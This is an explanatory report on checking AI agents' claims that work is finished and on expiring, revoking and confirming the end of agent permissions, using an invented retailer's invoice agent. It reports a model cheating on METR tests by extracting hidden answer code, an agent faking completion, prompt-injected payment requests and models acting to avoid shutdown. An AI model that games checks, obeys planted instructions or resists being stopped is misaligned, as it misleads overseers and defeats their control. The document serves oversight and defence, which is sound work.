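An evaluator also needs a rule for work that reaches the right result by a forbidden method. METR (2026) encountered this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon," the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. On some tasks the model cheated. In one, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted such runs:

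| How METR counts runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest for the same model and tasks. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all data for several long tasks. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

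The retailer faces the same choice on a smaller scale. If the agent empties the queue by marking difficult invoices as duplicates, no invoices remain and the job looks finished. The retailer's finishing condition rules out this method, so it should count the batch as unfinished. It should also keep a separate tally of such cases. Leaving these batches out of the statistics would exclude some of the hardest invoices and make the agent look more reliable than it is.

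### What each kind of check misses

The retailer can check the invoice agent's claim in four ways:

| Check | In the invoice case | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic test, a program that applies fixed rules | A script confirms that the two groups add up to 1,200 and that no invoice appears in both. | Anything the rules leave out, such as a payment matched to the wrong order. |
| Second model | A model reads the reasons on the exceptions list. | False reasons that sound convincing, and facts it has no access to. |
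| Person | The accounts manager examines the exceptions and 50 payments. | Rare errors outside the sample, and faults that a tired or hurried reader overlooks. |
| Observed outcome after a delay | The retailer watches for supplier complaints and returned payments over the next two months. | Errors that nobody reports, and any harm that occurs before the result is known. |

A deterministic test gives the same result for the same work, whatever the agent says about it. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) goes further by using ordinary code to detect when an investigation should end, leaving the model to reason about causes. This works well when a program can calculate whether the task is finished, but less well for software. In METR's study of maintainers, the agents' pass rate on the tests was 24 percentage points higher than their approval rate from maintainers, after adjustment for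 noise. The maintainers rejected work for reasons ranging from poor style to code that did not fix the problem.

Tests can also be too strict and reject valid work. OpenAI has warned about this, but METR found little sign of it in its sample. When maintainers looked at work that the tests had rejected, they found a valid solution for only one of 27 problems.

A second model can assess things that are hard to express as rules, but it needs clear instructions on what to check. Cemri and colleagues found that verifiers in multi-agent systems often made only superficial checks. In one system, adding a check against the overall objective improved task success by 15.6 percent.

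Human reviewers are inconsistent too. As a baseline, METR asked the maintainers to review human-written code that their projects had already accepted, without telling them who wrote it, and the maintainers accepted only 68 percent of it. A single reviewer's rejection is therefore weak evidence that work is unfinished, particularly when the objection concerns style.

The accounts manager's sample can reveal a widespread problem but could easily miss a rare one. If 5 percent of the agent's payments are wrong, a random sample of 50 has about a 92 percent chance of including at least one wrong payment. If 1 percent are wrong, the chance is only about 40 percent. If rare errors are expensive, the manager should check all the largest payments and sample the rest.

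Waiting for the outcome comes closest to measuring what the retailer wants, but it reveals some errors more reliably than others, because an unpaid supplier will complain while an overpaid one may say nothing. It also comes too late to stop a payment that has already left the bank. It is mainly useful for showing which earlier checks were wrong, so the retailer should keep each check's verdict and compare it with what happened later.

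### An invented calculation

Suppose the retailer divides the backlog into 100 batches of 12 invoices, and the agent makes a completion claim for each. In this hypothetical case 70 claims are true. The evaluator accepts 95 percent of the true claims and 30 percent of the false ones:

| | Claims | Evaluator accepts | Evaluator sends back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch finished | 70 | 66.5 | 3.5 |
| Batch unfinished | 30 | 9 | 21 |
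| Total | 100 | 75.5 | 24.5 |

The fractions are averages over many sets of 100 claims. Of the 75.5 accepted claims, 9 are wrong, so an evaluator that correctly accepts 95 percent of finished batches can still be wrong in about 12 percent of its acceptances.

If each wrong acceptance costs $400 in late fees and staff time, the nine errors cost $3,600, or about $48 per accepted claim. A person could review each accepted batch for $15, or $1,132.50 in total. If the review catches every error, the retailer saves $2,467.50. The review still saves money if it catches only about a third of the wrong acceptances.

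If reviews are this cheap and accurate, the evaluator adds little. Reviewing all 100 claims without it would cost $1,500, so it saves $367.50 in reviews, less than $4 per claim. If it is worth its cost, that is mainly because it returns faults to the agent quickly, so the agent can fix them before a person looks.

The result changes if the agent is more reliable. A $15 review breaks even when 3.75 percent of accepted claims are wrong, because 3.75 percent of $400 is $15. If 93 percent of claims were true, close to the rate in Advani's conversations, about 2.3 percent of the claims accepted by the same evaluator would be wrong. Reviewing every batch would then cost more than it saved, and whoever has authority to accept the work would do better to review a sample and the batches with the most money at stake.

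The evaluator is more likely to accept unfinished work by mistake if the agent can keep resubmitting it. Suppose the agent submits an unfinished batch up to three times without fixing anything, and each submission has an independent 30 percent chance of passing. The chance that the batch gets through is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. The retailer should therefore limit resubmissions and send the batch to a person once the agent reaches the limit.

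Adding a second evaluator helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the two had the same error rates and made errors independently, both would accept only 2.7 of the 30 false claims on average. If the same confident wording misleads them both, they could still accept all nine that the first accepts. A script that queries the accounting system would be a safer second check.

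## Making permissions end when the need for them ends

Accepting an agent's work does not end the agent's access. If the accounts manager signs off the backlog on 10 May, the invoice agent's payment token keeps working until it expires or is revoked. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses its title phrase for access that remains usable after the need that justified it has ended.

Part of the danger is prompt injection, in which text the agent reads, such as a supplier's email, contains an instruction that the model treats as part of its task. Such an email could lead to a payment while the agent's payment token is valid, but the payment system refuses the request once the token is no longer valid.

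Access can also end too soon. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "authorization decay" both for a token that outlasts its task and for one that expires halfway through, forcing the agent to ask for permission again.

### Five ways to end a permission

| How it ends | In the invoice case | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
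|---|---|---|---|
| At a set time | The payment token stops working 60 minutes after issue. | It works even if nobody remembers the agent. | Someone has to guess the duration before the work starts. |
| On an event | Access ends when the accounting system shows the payment as scheduled. | It follows the need itself. | If the event never happens, access never ends. |
| After a count of uses | The token allows one payment. | It limits the damage however fast the agent works. | A failed attempt may use up the allowance. |
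| By failure to renew | Access lasts ten minutes at a time, and a program renews it while the invoice is open. | Inaction ends access, but long work can continue. | If the renewing program breaks down, the agent loses access. |
| By revocation | An administrator withdraws the token after a complaint. | It can respond to something nobody foresaw. | Someone has to notice the problem, and every system that accepts the token has to learn of the withdrawal. |

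Limiting the number of times a token can be used suits software that works quickly. An agent that makes one payment a second could make 3,600 payments before a 60-minute token expires, but a token limited to 40 payments would stop it after 40 seconds. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, an identity standards body, recommends such limits because revocation may arrive late. They don't restrict the size of each payment, so the retailer would also need to cap the amount.

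The retailer should decide in advance what will cause it to revoke a permission. Surapani and colleagues list completed tasks, cancelled workflows, leaked credentials, abnormal patterns of calls, and changes to the agent itself, such as a new model or new instructions. If the retailer approved payment access based on tests of the old model, the results may not hold for the new one.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose letting agents keep standing access for routine work that is easy to reverse. For high-stakes work, they propose access that begins when a task needs it and ends with the task. Under this proposal, the invoice agent could keep its access to the product catalog for months but receive payment access one invoice at a time.

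### Access tokens, refresh tokens and offline checks

An agent that uses OAuth often holds two kinds of credential. It presents an access token to a service, such as the payment system, to prove it is authorized. It uses a refresh token to get new access tokens without asking the user again. Watson (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration*, stresses that a refresh token cannot extend the user's authorization and only provides new access tokens within the period the user has already allowed.

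Watson's document is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the OAuth standards. It proposes that servers tell programs how long their authorization lasts and how long they may hold a refresh token without exchanging it. In its example, a user allows access for 10 days and the server requires an exchange at least every 7 days. If the program exchanges its token on day 2, the server reports that 8 days of authorization are left. If it makes another exchange on day 7, the authorization and the new token both have 3 days left. But if it holds the first refresh token until day 8, the exchange fails, even though the user's authorization has 2 days left. If a manager suspends an agent for eight days, the agent could lose its access this way even though nobody meant to withdraw it.

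Revocation is less certain than expiry because it depends on how services check tokens. According to Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, an access token can be self-contained, so that a service can check it without contacting the server that issued it. Such an offline check is fast, but it cannot reveal a later withdrawal:

1. At 10:00 the issuing server gives the invoice agent a self-contained token that expires at 11:00.
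2. At 10:07 the retailer revokes the token, and the issuing server marks it as invalid.
3. At 10:20 the agent presents the token to the payment system, which reads the expiry time in the token and accepts it.

The token could work for another 40 minutes. The payment system could close this gap by checking the token with the issuing server on every use, but this would add traffic and make the payment system dependent on that server. The issuing server could instead notify the payment system of each revocation. It could also issue short-lived access tokens and revoke the refresh token. If access tokens lasted ten minutes, a revocation at 10:07 would end the agent's access by 10:10.

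Revoking only the refresh token may not end access at once. The OAuth revocation standard requires servers to support revocation of refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. Even a server that supports both may take time to inform its other machines. A server also sends the same success response for a token it has revoked and for one it does not recognize, so a script that submits a mistyped token would report success while the real token still worked. An administrator should therefore check the server's list of active tokens, if it has one.

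### How PORTICO closes a permission

Santos-Grueiro built PORTICO, a monitor that sits between a programming agent's model and its tools. Before the run, someone writes a task contract that lists the agent's initial access, the additional access it may request, the events that end each grant, and anything that stays forbidden. The main example is a request to add an optional timeout setting, first in the file `src/api.py` and then in `src/serialization.py`:

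1. The agent starts with access to the API file, its test file and the command that runs the test.
2. The model tries to read `notes/packaging.md`, and PORTICO refuses because the contract forbids it.
3. The model requests access to the serialization file. The contract allows this request, so PORTICO issues temporary references called handles, one for reading the file and one for writing to it. The request doesn't open the file, but the handles appear among the agent's available tools at its next step.
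4. The model uses the handles to read and edit the file.
5. The test passes. PORTICO treats this as the closing event, ends the grant and removes the handles from the agent's tools.
6. The model tries to use an old handle again, and PORTICO rejects the call before anything happens to the file.

The file's name may still appear in the conversation after the fifth step, but the name alone gives no access. To work on the file again, the agent needs a new grant, which requires both a request and a fresh event from a source PORTICO trusts, such as a person's approval or the start of a new phase.

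In PORTICO, a closing event must come from the result of a test that PORTICO launched, a signal from the software that manages the workflow, or a decision by an authenticated person. If the model writes that the subtask is complete, PORTICO logs the claim but neither closes nor extends the grant.

Santos-Grueiro calls the underlying rule "no-stale-use". Once a grant has closed, the agent must not be able to use any permission that depends on it. In symbols:

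α ∉ Vₜ for every t ≥ c

Here α is one permission issued under the grant, Vₜ is the set of permissions the agent can use at turn t, and c is the first turn after the monitor has processed the closing event. If the monitor later grants access to the same file, it creates a new permission, α′, and the old handle still doesn't work.

### What the tests found

To isolate the effect of closing grants, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that gave the agent the same initial access and the same grants at the same turns, but never withdrew them:

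| Test | PORTICO | Grants never withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Original task finished | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Later reuse rejected | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Forbidden writes carried out, in scripted cases | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Forbidden actions carried out, with a live model | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Tasks finished in a further test on real software projects | 31 of 42 | 42 of 42 |

The six live cases covered file writes, changes to version-control data and network requests. In these cases, a language model used its permission once for legitimate work and then received a planted instruction to use it again.

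The comparison system had no way to withdraw a grant, which makes the perfect scores less surprising. They show that PORTICO's mechanism worked in these cases, but they don't measure how often agents reuse old permissions in ordinary work. Santos-Grueiro describes the scripted write test as a check that the protocol behaves as designed, and warns against treating the live cases as estimates of how often an attack would succeed.

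PORTICO hides expired permissions from the model and also rejects any attempt to use them. A comparison system that kept a broad range of actions visible but applied the same checks to each attempted action also carried out none of the forbidden actions in the live cases. An organization that can't change what its agents see could therefore still prevent reuse of expired permissions by checking each action. Hiding permissions did not consistently reduce the number of blocked attempts. In one group of tests, PORTICO blocked 67 attempts and the other system blocked 84, but in another, PORTICO blocked 48 and the other system blocked 39.

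Closing grants can prevent an agent from finishing its work. The last row of the table shows that PORTICO left 11 of the 42 tasks unfinished, although the agent stayed within its permitted scope in all of them. Santos-Grueiro attributes the unfinished tasks to contracts that closed access too early, contracts that gave the agent no way to regain it, and models that did not request it again. An unfinished task is at least easier to notice than a leftover permission, because whoever assigned the task can see that it isn't done.

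The agent finished far more tasks when it could request more access. In a set of controlled programming tasks, many of which required files outside the agent's initial access, PORTICO completed 87 percent of runs, while a version that refused all additional access completed 21 percent. With a fixed list of allowed tools, the agent completed 97 percent, but some runs went outside their scope.

These were small tests of programming agents, mostly in projects built for the tests, and they did not include payment systems, databases or browsers. PORTICO's guarantee also assumes that every action passes through the monitor, which cannot stop an agent that reaches a file or the network another way. If the contract grants too much access, PORTICO will too. Actions already under way when a grant closes need separate controls.

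### Who decides that the subtask is finished

A permission set to end on an event depends on an accurate judgment that the event has happened. PORTICO's example relies on a passing test for that judgment. But the test might pass before the agent has finished with the file, and the agent would then lose access it still needs. If the test never passes, the permission remains open until something else ends it.

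When no test can check whether a subtask is finished, the obvious evidence is the agent's own claim that it is. Relying on that claim gives the agent control over how long its access lasts. Cemri and colleagues found that agents can fail to notice that they have finished, so access that depends on the agent's announcement could stay open too long.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that whoever delegated the task should close it after checking the result. That way the agent doesn't control its own access, but the check takes time. The retailer's accounts manager has five working days to accept the backlog, and the agent has no reason to make payments from it in that time. The retailer could withdraw payment access when the agent submits the work and issue a new grant if the manager sends something back.

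Setting permissions to expire at a fixed time avoids these judgments, and it works even if the agent, the harness and the manager all fail to act. But a permission can then expire while the agent still needs it. For example, a token could expire after the invoice agent has told a supplier to expect payment but before it has scheduled one. Watson expects interruptions to affect background programs most, because no user is present to renew the authorization.

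Very long-lived tokens would avoid such interruptions, but they would again leave the agent with authority it no longer needs. Surapani and colleagues warn that people grow tired of frequent approval requests and start to give broad approvals that the system saves. South suggests sending the request to the user's own device so that the agent can continue with other work while it waits. This makes each approval less disruptive, but someone still has to read the request.

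Short grants that a program can renew are a compromise. Every ten minutes, the program that issues payment tokens could check that the invoice is still open, the run is within its budget, and no manager has suspended the agent. If any check fails, the program does not renew the grant, so access ends when the current grant expires, even if a revocation notice is lost.

The checks are essential because a program that renews the grant at every request effectively gives the agent permanent access, even if each grant lasts only ten minutes. Checking only whether the invoice is open isn't enough, because the program would keep renewing access for an agent stuck in a loop. The renewing program also becomes a point of failure, since an outage would cut off every agent that depends on it.

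For access to payments, a sensible default is a short renewable grant that ends early when the subtask closes and cannot be renewed past a final date. Santos-Grueiro did not test timed or renewable grants against closing events, so this recommendation is based on reasoning rather than measurement. For access that can do little harm, a simple time limit may be enough.

### Forty invoices and a 60-minute token

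Suppose the invoice agent needs payment access for seven minutes to handle each of the day's 40 new invoices, and the retailer issues a separate 60-minute token for each one. The agent then has 53 minutes of surplus access per invoice, which adds up to 2,120 minutes, or about 35 hours, across the 40 invoices each day.

The total can exceed 24 hours because the tokens overlap. If the invoices are spread evenly over an eight-hour day, the agent starts one every 12 minutes. For most of the day it holds five valid tokens but needs at most one.

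The 35-hour figure is a fair measure if each token opens a different supplier's account. If all the tokens open the same account, overlapping time should count only once. The account is then open to the agent for 528 minutes, of which it needs 280, so the surplus is 248 minutes, or just over four hours. The retailer should work out what each token opens before comparing totals.

| Rule | Surplus per invoice | Total over 40 invoices | If one invoice takes 70 minutes |
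|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token | 53 minutes | About 35 hours | The agent loses access ten minutes before it finishes. |
| 10-minute token, no renewal | 3 minutes | 2 hours | The agent loses access with an hour of work left. |
| 10-minute token, renewable while the invoice is open | 3 minutes | 2 hours | Six renewals carry the agent to the end. |
| Access ends when the payment is scheduled | Almost none | Almost none | Access continues until the payment is scheduled. |

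The surplus in the last row is close to zero only if the payment system detects immediately that access has ended. If it checked a 60-minute token offline, the surplus would still be 53 minutes. The renewable token adds no requests for an ordinary invoice, because seven minutes fit within one grant.

### Narrowing permission when an agent delegates

If the invoice agent shared its own credentials with the second agent, which only needs to write to suppliers, both would be able to make payments. Surapani and colleagues describe how this could go wrong. A user asks an agent to summarize invoices from an inbox, and one email contains a request to make a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own task was only to read. The finance agent holds a valid credential, so the payment goes through.

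Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent should pass on only the access that the subtask requires. The permission should specify the allowed operations as well as the systems, such as read-only access to certain rows of a database. The second agent could then read the disputed invoices and message those suppliers, but not open the payment system. Its permission should also end no later than the invoice agent's.

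An agent may be fit to use a permission without being fit to decide who else should have it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest separate rules on which permissions an agent may pass on. The retailer could let the invoice agent pass on mailbox access but require a person's approval before it passes on payment access.

South describes two ways to issue the narrower permission. In token exchange, the first agent requests a more limited token for the second from a central server. Each request takes time, but the server has a record of which tokens exist, which makes them easier to revoke. With two other token formats, Macaroons and Biscuits, an agent can add restrictions to its own token and hand over the result without contacting the issuer. This is faster and suits networks with no central server, but the issuer may have no record of how many narrower copies exist or who holds them.

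South calls revocation in these chains a largely unsolved problem. If the retailer withdraws the invoice agent's access, there is no clear way to inform every service that accepts a token derived from it. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets systems notify one another of such events in near real time, but only if they implement it. Tomašev and colleagues propose a system that would cancel tokens along the whole chain as soon as it detects suspicious behavior. The design is untested and would depend on the same kind of notification. Until such notification is reliable, short lifetimes and limited counts at least restrict what a leftover token can do.

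To revoke access correctly, the retailer also needs to know where each permission came from. In the main example in *ResidualAuth* (2026), by Choi, Jeong and colleagues, an organization revokes its grant to one agent and a second agent then tries to export data. The export must not go ahead if the second agent's permission depended entirely on the first agent's, but it may if the organization had also granted the second agent access directly. Before the revocation, each agent's access is the same in both cases, so a list of current permissions cannot show which case applies.

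Choi and colleagues tested whether language models could make such decisions, using pairs of cases that looked the same at first but required opposite answers. Given only short extracts from the history of grants, four models got both answers right in at most 2 of 16 pairs. When the researchers also gave them the correct decision from a trusted record, the models got both right in 15 or 16 pairs. The extracts could leave out the grant that mattered, so the low scores partly reflect missing information. But in other tests, models gave wrong answers even when their notes contained enough information to answer correctly.

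Ordinary software should therefore record each grant and work out the consequences of revoking it. The record should show who issued the grant, which agent received it, which earlier grant it depends on, which task it serves and when it ends. Withdrawing an agent's tokens leaves its identity in place, so a service could issue it new tokens unless the retailer also blocks this.

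## Stopping a running agent and confirming that it has stopped

Revoking an agent's access can keep it from starting new work, but doesn't recall work it has already handed to another system. Suppose the accounts manager finds out that the invoice agent has been paying the wrong supplier, and orders it to stop. Some payment requests may already be queued at the payment service, the second agent may be writing to suppliers, and the harness will start another run tomorrow. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives a similar example, in which the business would have to check whether each payment was pending, completed or still possible to stop. A late effect is a change that takes place after someone has told the agent to stop.

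### Five kinds of stop

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, compare what different ways of stopping an agent establish and what they leave open. The table applies their comparison to the invoice agent and adds pausing:

| Kind of stop | In the invoice case | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | A manager holds the current run between two steps. | If the pause works, the agent takes no further steps until someone resumes it. Its notes and history remain. | The credentials still work, and other systems carry on with anything the agent gave them. |
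| Cancelling | The harness asks the second agent to drop a query. | The second agent accepted the request or tried to act on it. | The query, or other work that came out of it, may still lead to an email. |
| Ending the process | An administrator shuts down the program that runs the agent. | That program is no longer running. | Remote tasks, timers, queued messages and credentials may remain. |
| Revoking credentials | An administrator withdraws the payment token. | The issuing server no longer accepts that token. | Tokens derived from it may still work, and so may requests that the payment system accepted earlier. |
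| Blocking effects at the receiving system | The payment system refuses every new request made under the agent's authority. | That system accepts nothing more under this authority, whichever program sends the request. | Actions it accepted before the block may go ahead, and other systems may have no block. |

How much a cancellation can stop depends on how far the task has progressed. A system that has not yet accepted a task can discard it. Later, the task may be in a stored queue, or have its own credentials and helpers. Near the end, the cancellation may arrive at the same moment as a payment. MCP and A2A therefore treat cancellation as a request. Zhu and Wang consider this the right design, because a remote system can't guarantee that it will stop work that is already irreversible.

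If an agent can be stopped only through its harness or its model, the stop may fail. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that the stop controls in six widely used agent frameworks did not reliably prevent effects after the stop. Models have also acted to avoid shutdown in experiments, including an Anthropic simulation that an Australian minister cited, according to AInauten's *AI models already ‘doing things their creators never intended’*. A block in the payment system does not depend on the harness or the model working as intended.

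The problem is larger for the most capable AI systems. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that such systems run across many computers, so shutting down one machine would not stop them, and that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. The invoice agent is an easier case because the retailer can list the few systems that carry out its actions.

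### A payment after every sign of a stop

Zhu and Wang describe a case in which three separate signs suggest that an agent has stopped, and a late effect still follows. With invented times and amounts, it could happen to the retailer like this:

1. At 10:00 the invoice agent requests a payment of $8,000. The payment service checks the agent's token, reserves the money and stores the request in a queue.
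2. At 10:02 the manager cancels the task, and the service acknowledges the cancellation.
3. At 10:03 an administrator revokes the payment token, and the issuing server confirms this.
4. At 10:04 the agent's process exits.
5. At 10:06 a worker program at the payment service takes the request from the queue and pays the supplier with the reserved money.

Each confirmation the manager received was accurate. The service had acknowledged the cancellation, the token no longer worked and the process was gone. But the worker program did not check the token, because the service had already done so when the request arrived.

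The payment service could have checked the token with the issuing server at 10:00 and correctly learned that it was valid. To prevent the payment, the service would have to check again at 10:06 whether the request was still authorized. Self-contained tokens cause a different failure, because a service that checks them offline can accept them after they have been revoked.

### Agents that outlive the one that started them

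The second agent raises the same problem on a larger scale, because it can keep producing new effects after the invoice agent's process has ended. If it has delegated work in turn, its helpers can continue too.

The retailer should therefore keep its record of grants and delegations outside the invoice agent. Otherwise, an administrator who has shut that agent down may have no way to find out what it started.

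Stopping every agent on the list can be a mistake too. Suppose the purchasing department also uses the second agent to ask suppliers about late deliveries. If the accounts department withdraws its authority and the harness shuts down the second agent, the delivery queries also stop, which nobody wanted. If the harness leaves the agent running, it might use the purchasing department's permission to finish the accounts queries.

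Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, calculate which agents should lose their authority when someone withdraws one delegation. They assume that an agent keeps its authority as long as one valid chain of delegations connects it to an original authorizing party. The agents to stop are then

T(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G − e)

G is the record of who delegated to whom, e is the withdrawn delegation, and reach(G) is the set of agents that have at least one valid chain. The backslash means "except", so T(e) contains the agents that had a valid chain before the withdrawal but not after.

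When the accounts department withdraws, the second agent still has a chain through purchasing, so T(e) is empty and no agent loses its authority. A rule that stops an agent and everything below it would have shut down the second agent and all its helpers.

A rule that covers only one organization's records can miss agents that should also be stopped. If purchasing had no claim on the second agent, and the second agent had delegated translation to an agent at another company, both agents should lose their authority. A search of the retailer's own records would find only the second agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, notes that an organization can act alone on all its own agents but can't reach every agent this way once agents work across organizations. The retailer would have to ask the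 other company to act and to provide evidence that it had.

Withdrawals of authorization that happen together need to be evaluated together. If accounts and purchasing both withdraw on the same day, a program that handles each request separately finds each time that the other department still authorizes the second agent, so it stops nothing even though no valid chain of authorization remains.

Liu and colleagues tested their rule on 500 recorded runs of workflows built with LangGraph, a common framework for agents. In 320 cases, a shared agent still had another source of authority, but stopping everything below the withdrawn delegation would have cut it off. The rule preserved all 320. The runs repeated 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, so they covered far fewer than 500 distinct situations. On 200 randomly generated records with shared agents, stopping everything below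 cut off too many agents for 63.5 to 100 percent of the delegations tested, depending on how the researchers chose the delegations. These figures don't measure how often companies share agents.

The formula doesn't fit work that needs two approvals at once. If the second agent may discuss refunds only when both departments agree, those discussions should end when either department withdraws its approval. Zhu and Wang therefore record which combinations of approvals would be sufficient for each piece of work, and which combination the work is using. After a withdrawal, the work can continue only if the software makes a new authorization decision that moves it to another sufficient combination. The move may not change the remaining operation or widen its effects. For example, the purchasing department's permission to ask about deliveries would not let the second agent finish a query about a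 supplier's bank details.

VERA determines who keeps their authority, but a message that the second agent sent before the withdrawal can still have an effect afterwards.

### Closing off the old authority

Zhu and Wang propose a procedure that covers both the agents and the work they have already sent out. Its goal is quiescence, the state in which nothing started under a withdrawn permission can still cause a new effect:

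1. **Retire the authority.** A central ledger gives each grant of authority a version number. To stop the agent, the ledger permanently retires the current version, say version 7. From then on nobody can use version 7 to issue a token, delegate a task or widen a permission. The ledger also fixes the list of receiving systems to check and the list of messages that are in transit.
2. **Find the work that relies on it.** The software lists every task, credential, timer, queued message and reservation that is using version 7. Shared work either moves to another sufficient authority, as described above, or has to end.
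3. **Block new effects at each receiving system.** The payment system, the mail server and the accounting system each install a block on version 7. Each applies it at the last decision before an effect can go ahead without further permission.
4. **Account for messages in transit.** Every message from one system to another carries its own identifier. The software must match it to exactly one final outcome, which can be acceptance, rejection by the block, or expiry.
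5. **Report the result.** Each receiving system signs a statement of what it blocked, what it had already accepted and what remains open. A separate program combines the statements into one verdict.

Retiring the authority prevents new permissions, but it does not by itself stop the payment at 10:06. The queued request already has permission, and the payment service will accept it until the service's own block is in place.

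A request can also arrive while news of the stop is still spreading. Zhu and Wang let each receiving system decide such cases from the order of events in its own log, so the systems' clocks don't have to agree. If bₚ is the block at system p, then every action k that p accepts under the retired authority must satisfy

k ≺ₚ bₚ

which means that k comes before the block in p's log. The system refuses anything that comes later. For each earlier action that was still open at the time of the stop, or that slipped in before the block, it must produce a receipt with the exact action and its place in the log.

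The fourth step deals with messages that are in transit when the queues are checked. At 10:05, for example, the invoice agent's last query may have left its outgoing queue but not yet reached the second agent's incoming queue. Both systems could then correctly report that they hold no work. Comparing totals would not be enough, because if the invoice agent sent 46 queries and the second agent received 46, one could still be missing and another could have arrived twice. Matching the identifiers of sent and received queries reveals both errors.

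### Quiescent, not quiescent or indeterminate

The combined verdict is "quiescent" only if every listed system has installed its block, every piece of work has an acceptable outcome and every message in transit matches. It is "not quiescent" if the evidence shows a specific remaining problem, such as an open task. It is "indeterminate" if evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory. If one system has a known open task and another does not respond, the verdict is "not quiescent", because a known problem takes precedence over missing evidence.

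The two negative verdicts require different work. If the verdict is "not quiescent", somebody has to close the open task or move it to another authority. If it is "indeterminate", somebody has to obtain the missing evidence or isolate the system that can't provide it. Waiting does not change either verdict to "quiescent", so a program cannot count ten minutes of silence as success.

Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* similarly argues that an organization running military systems should not keep operating just because it can't prove that anything dangerous is happening. When it is uncertain, it should reduce permissions and operate more safely, in proportion to the risk. For the retailer, that could mean lowering the account's payment limit while the bank looks into a request.

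Quiescence is narrower than the everyday meaning of "stopped". The second agent may still be working for purchasing, and the invoice backlog may be unfinished. A payment that the bank accepted before its block may also still reach the supplier. Zhu and Wang count such a payment as part of an earlier action, not a new effect. Getting the money back is a separate task that needs its own authority.

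### What the tests show

Zhu and Wang tested their software on 17 cases with expected results fixed in advance, and it matched all 17. The most useful cases used a worker program that had already scheduled an effect and then acknowledged a cancellation:

| What the test did | Cases | What happened to the late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled only | 2 | The receiving system accepted it both times. |
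| Also retired the authority, with no block | 1 | The receiving system accepted it. |
| Also blocked it at the receiving system | 2 | The receiving system rejected it both times. |
| Restarted the software after the block | 1 | The receiving system rejected it. |
| Used a process with out-of-date information | 1 | The receiving system rejected it. |

The worker scheduled the same effect in every test before the tests diverged, so the block explains the difference. Other cases covered the verdicts. For instance, the software returned "indeterminate" when a system had no block or provided no evidence. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected all 44 records that Zhu and Wang had altered and resealed to look consistent.

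These tests ran a real worker program, but the payments and messages were harmless records on one machine, and the labels for outside services did not stand for actual services. The perfect score therefore shows that the software follows its own rules. Zhu and Wang also prove mathematically that the procedure never wrongly reports quiescence, but the proof assumes, among other things, that the list of receiving systems is complete. If the retailer leaves a second bank account off the list, the procedure could report "quiescent" while payments continue to leave that account.

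Some systems cannot be certified as stopped. If a bank offers no way to check a payment's status, install a block or confirm that a request has expired, the retailer sees the same thing whether or not a payment is waiting. No checking program can tell the difference, so it can only accurately report "indeterminate". A system that stays disconnected can also delay certification indefinitely.

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, also measured incomplete revocation, using 16 networked cloud computers. Eight of these ran gateways, programs that check an agent's calls before they reach a tool. Two receivers each passed revocation notices on to four gateways. Both receivers acknowledged and stored a notice, but the researchers had cut one receiver's connection to its gateways. Of the 225 calls in total, 112 were assigned to those four gateways, which allowed them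 all, and every one changed a file or a database. Once the researchers restored the connection, the gateways refused every call.

The share of about half follows from the way the researchers divided the calls, so it doesn't estimate how often revocation fails in practice. It does show that a stored and acknowledged notice is compatible with continued access. Liu and colleagues divide a revocation into six stages:

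1. The issuer records it.
2. The sender queues the notice.
3. The receiver acknowledges the notice.
4. The receiver stores the notice.
5. Every gateway enforces it.
6. Nobody observes a forbidden effect during a set period afterwards.

Only the last two show that access has ended in practice. Just one of eight test cases was a complete revocation. A rule that relied on the receiver's stored copy wrongly declared the other seven complete, and a rule that relied on confirmations from every gateway was wrong in five.

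Liu and colleagues also revoked access while a live agent was working on ten tasks, each attempted twice under each condition. When the gateways enforced the revocation, the agent made 31 further calls, all of which failed. When one gateway connection was missing, it made 344 further calls, which all got through and caused 145 changes. An agent that meets no refusal may carry on, so a missed gateway can let through far more than the one action already under way.

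### When an orderly stop is safer

An immediate stop interrupts the agent at whatever point it has reached. If an administrator ends the invoice agent's process after it has scheduled a payment but before it has recorded the payment, the next run may find no record and schedule the payment again. In an orderly stop, the harness gives the agent no new invoices, lets it finish the current one, has it list its open queries, and then ends the run.

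Other people may also rely on the agent. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, an executive at the services company Concentrix advises mapping who uses an agent and what depends on it, then deactivating it without removing it so that the organization can restore it quickly. An executive at the software company ThoughtSpot argues in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* that shutting down everything to halt one agent could do more harm than the incident. The alternative is to revoke one agent's access to one system, which is easier if each agent has its own identity, as a specialist recommends in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. That article also reports proposed US duties for developers to keep the ability to halt their most powerful systems.

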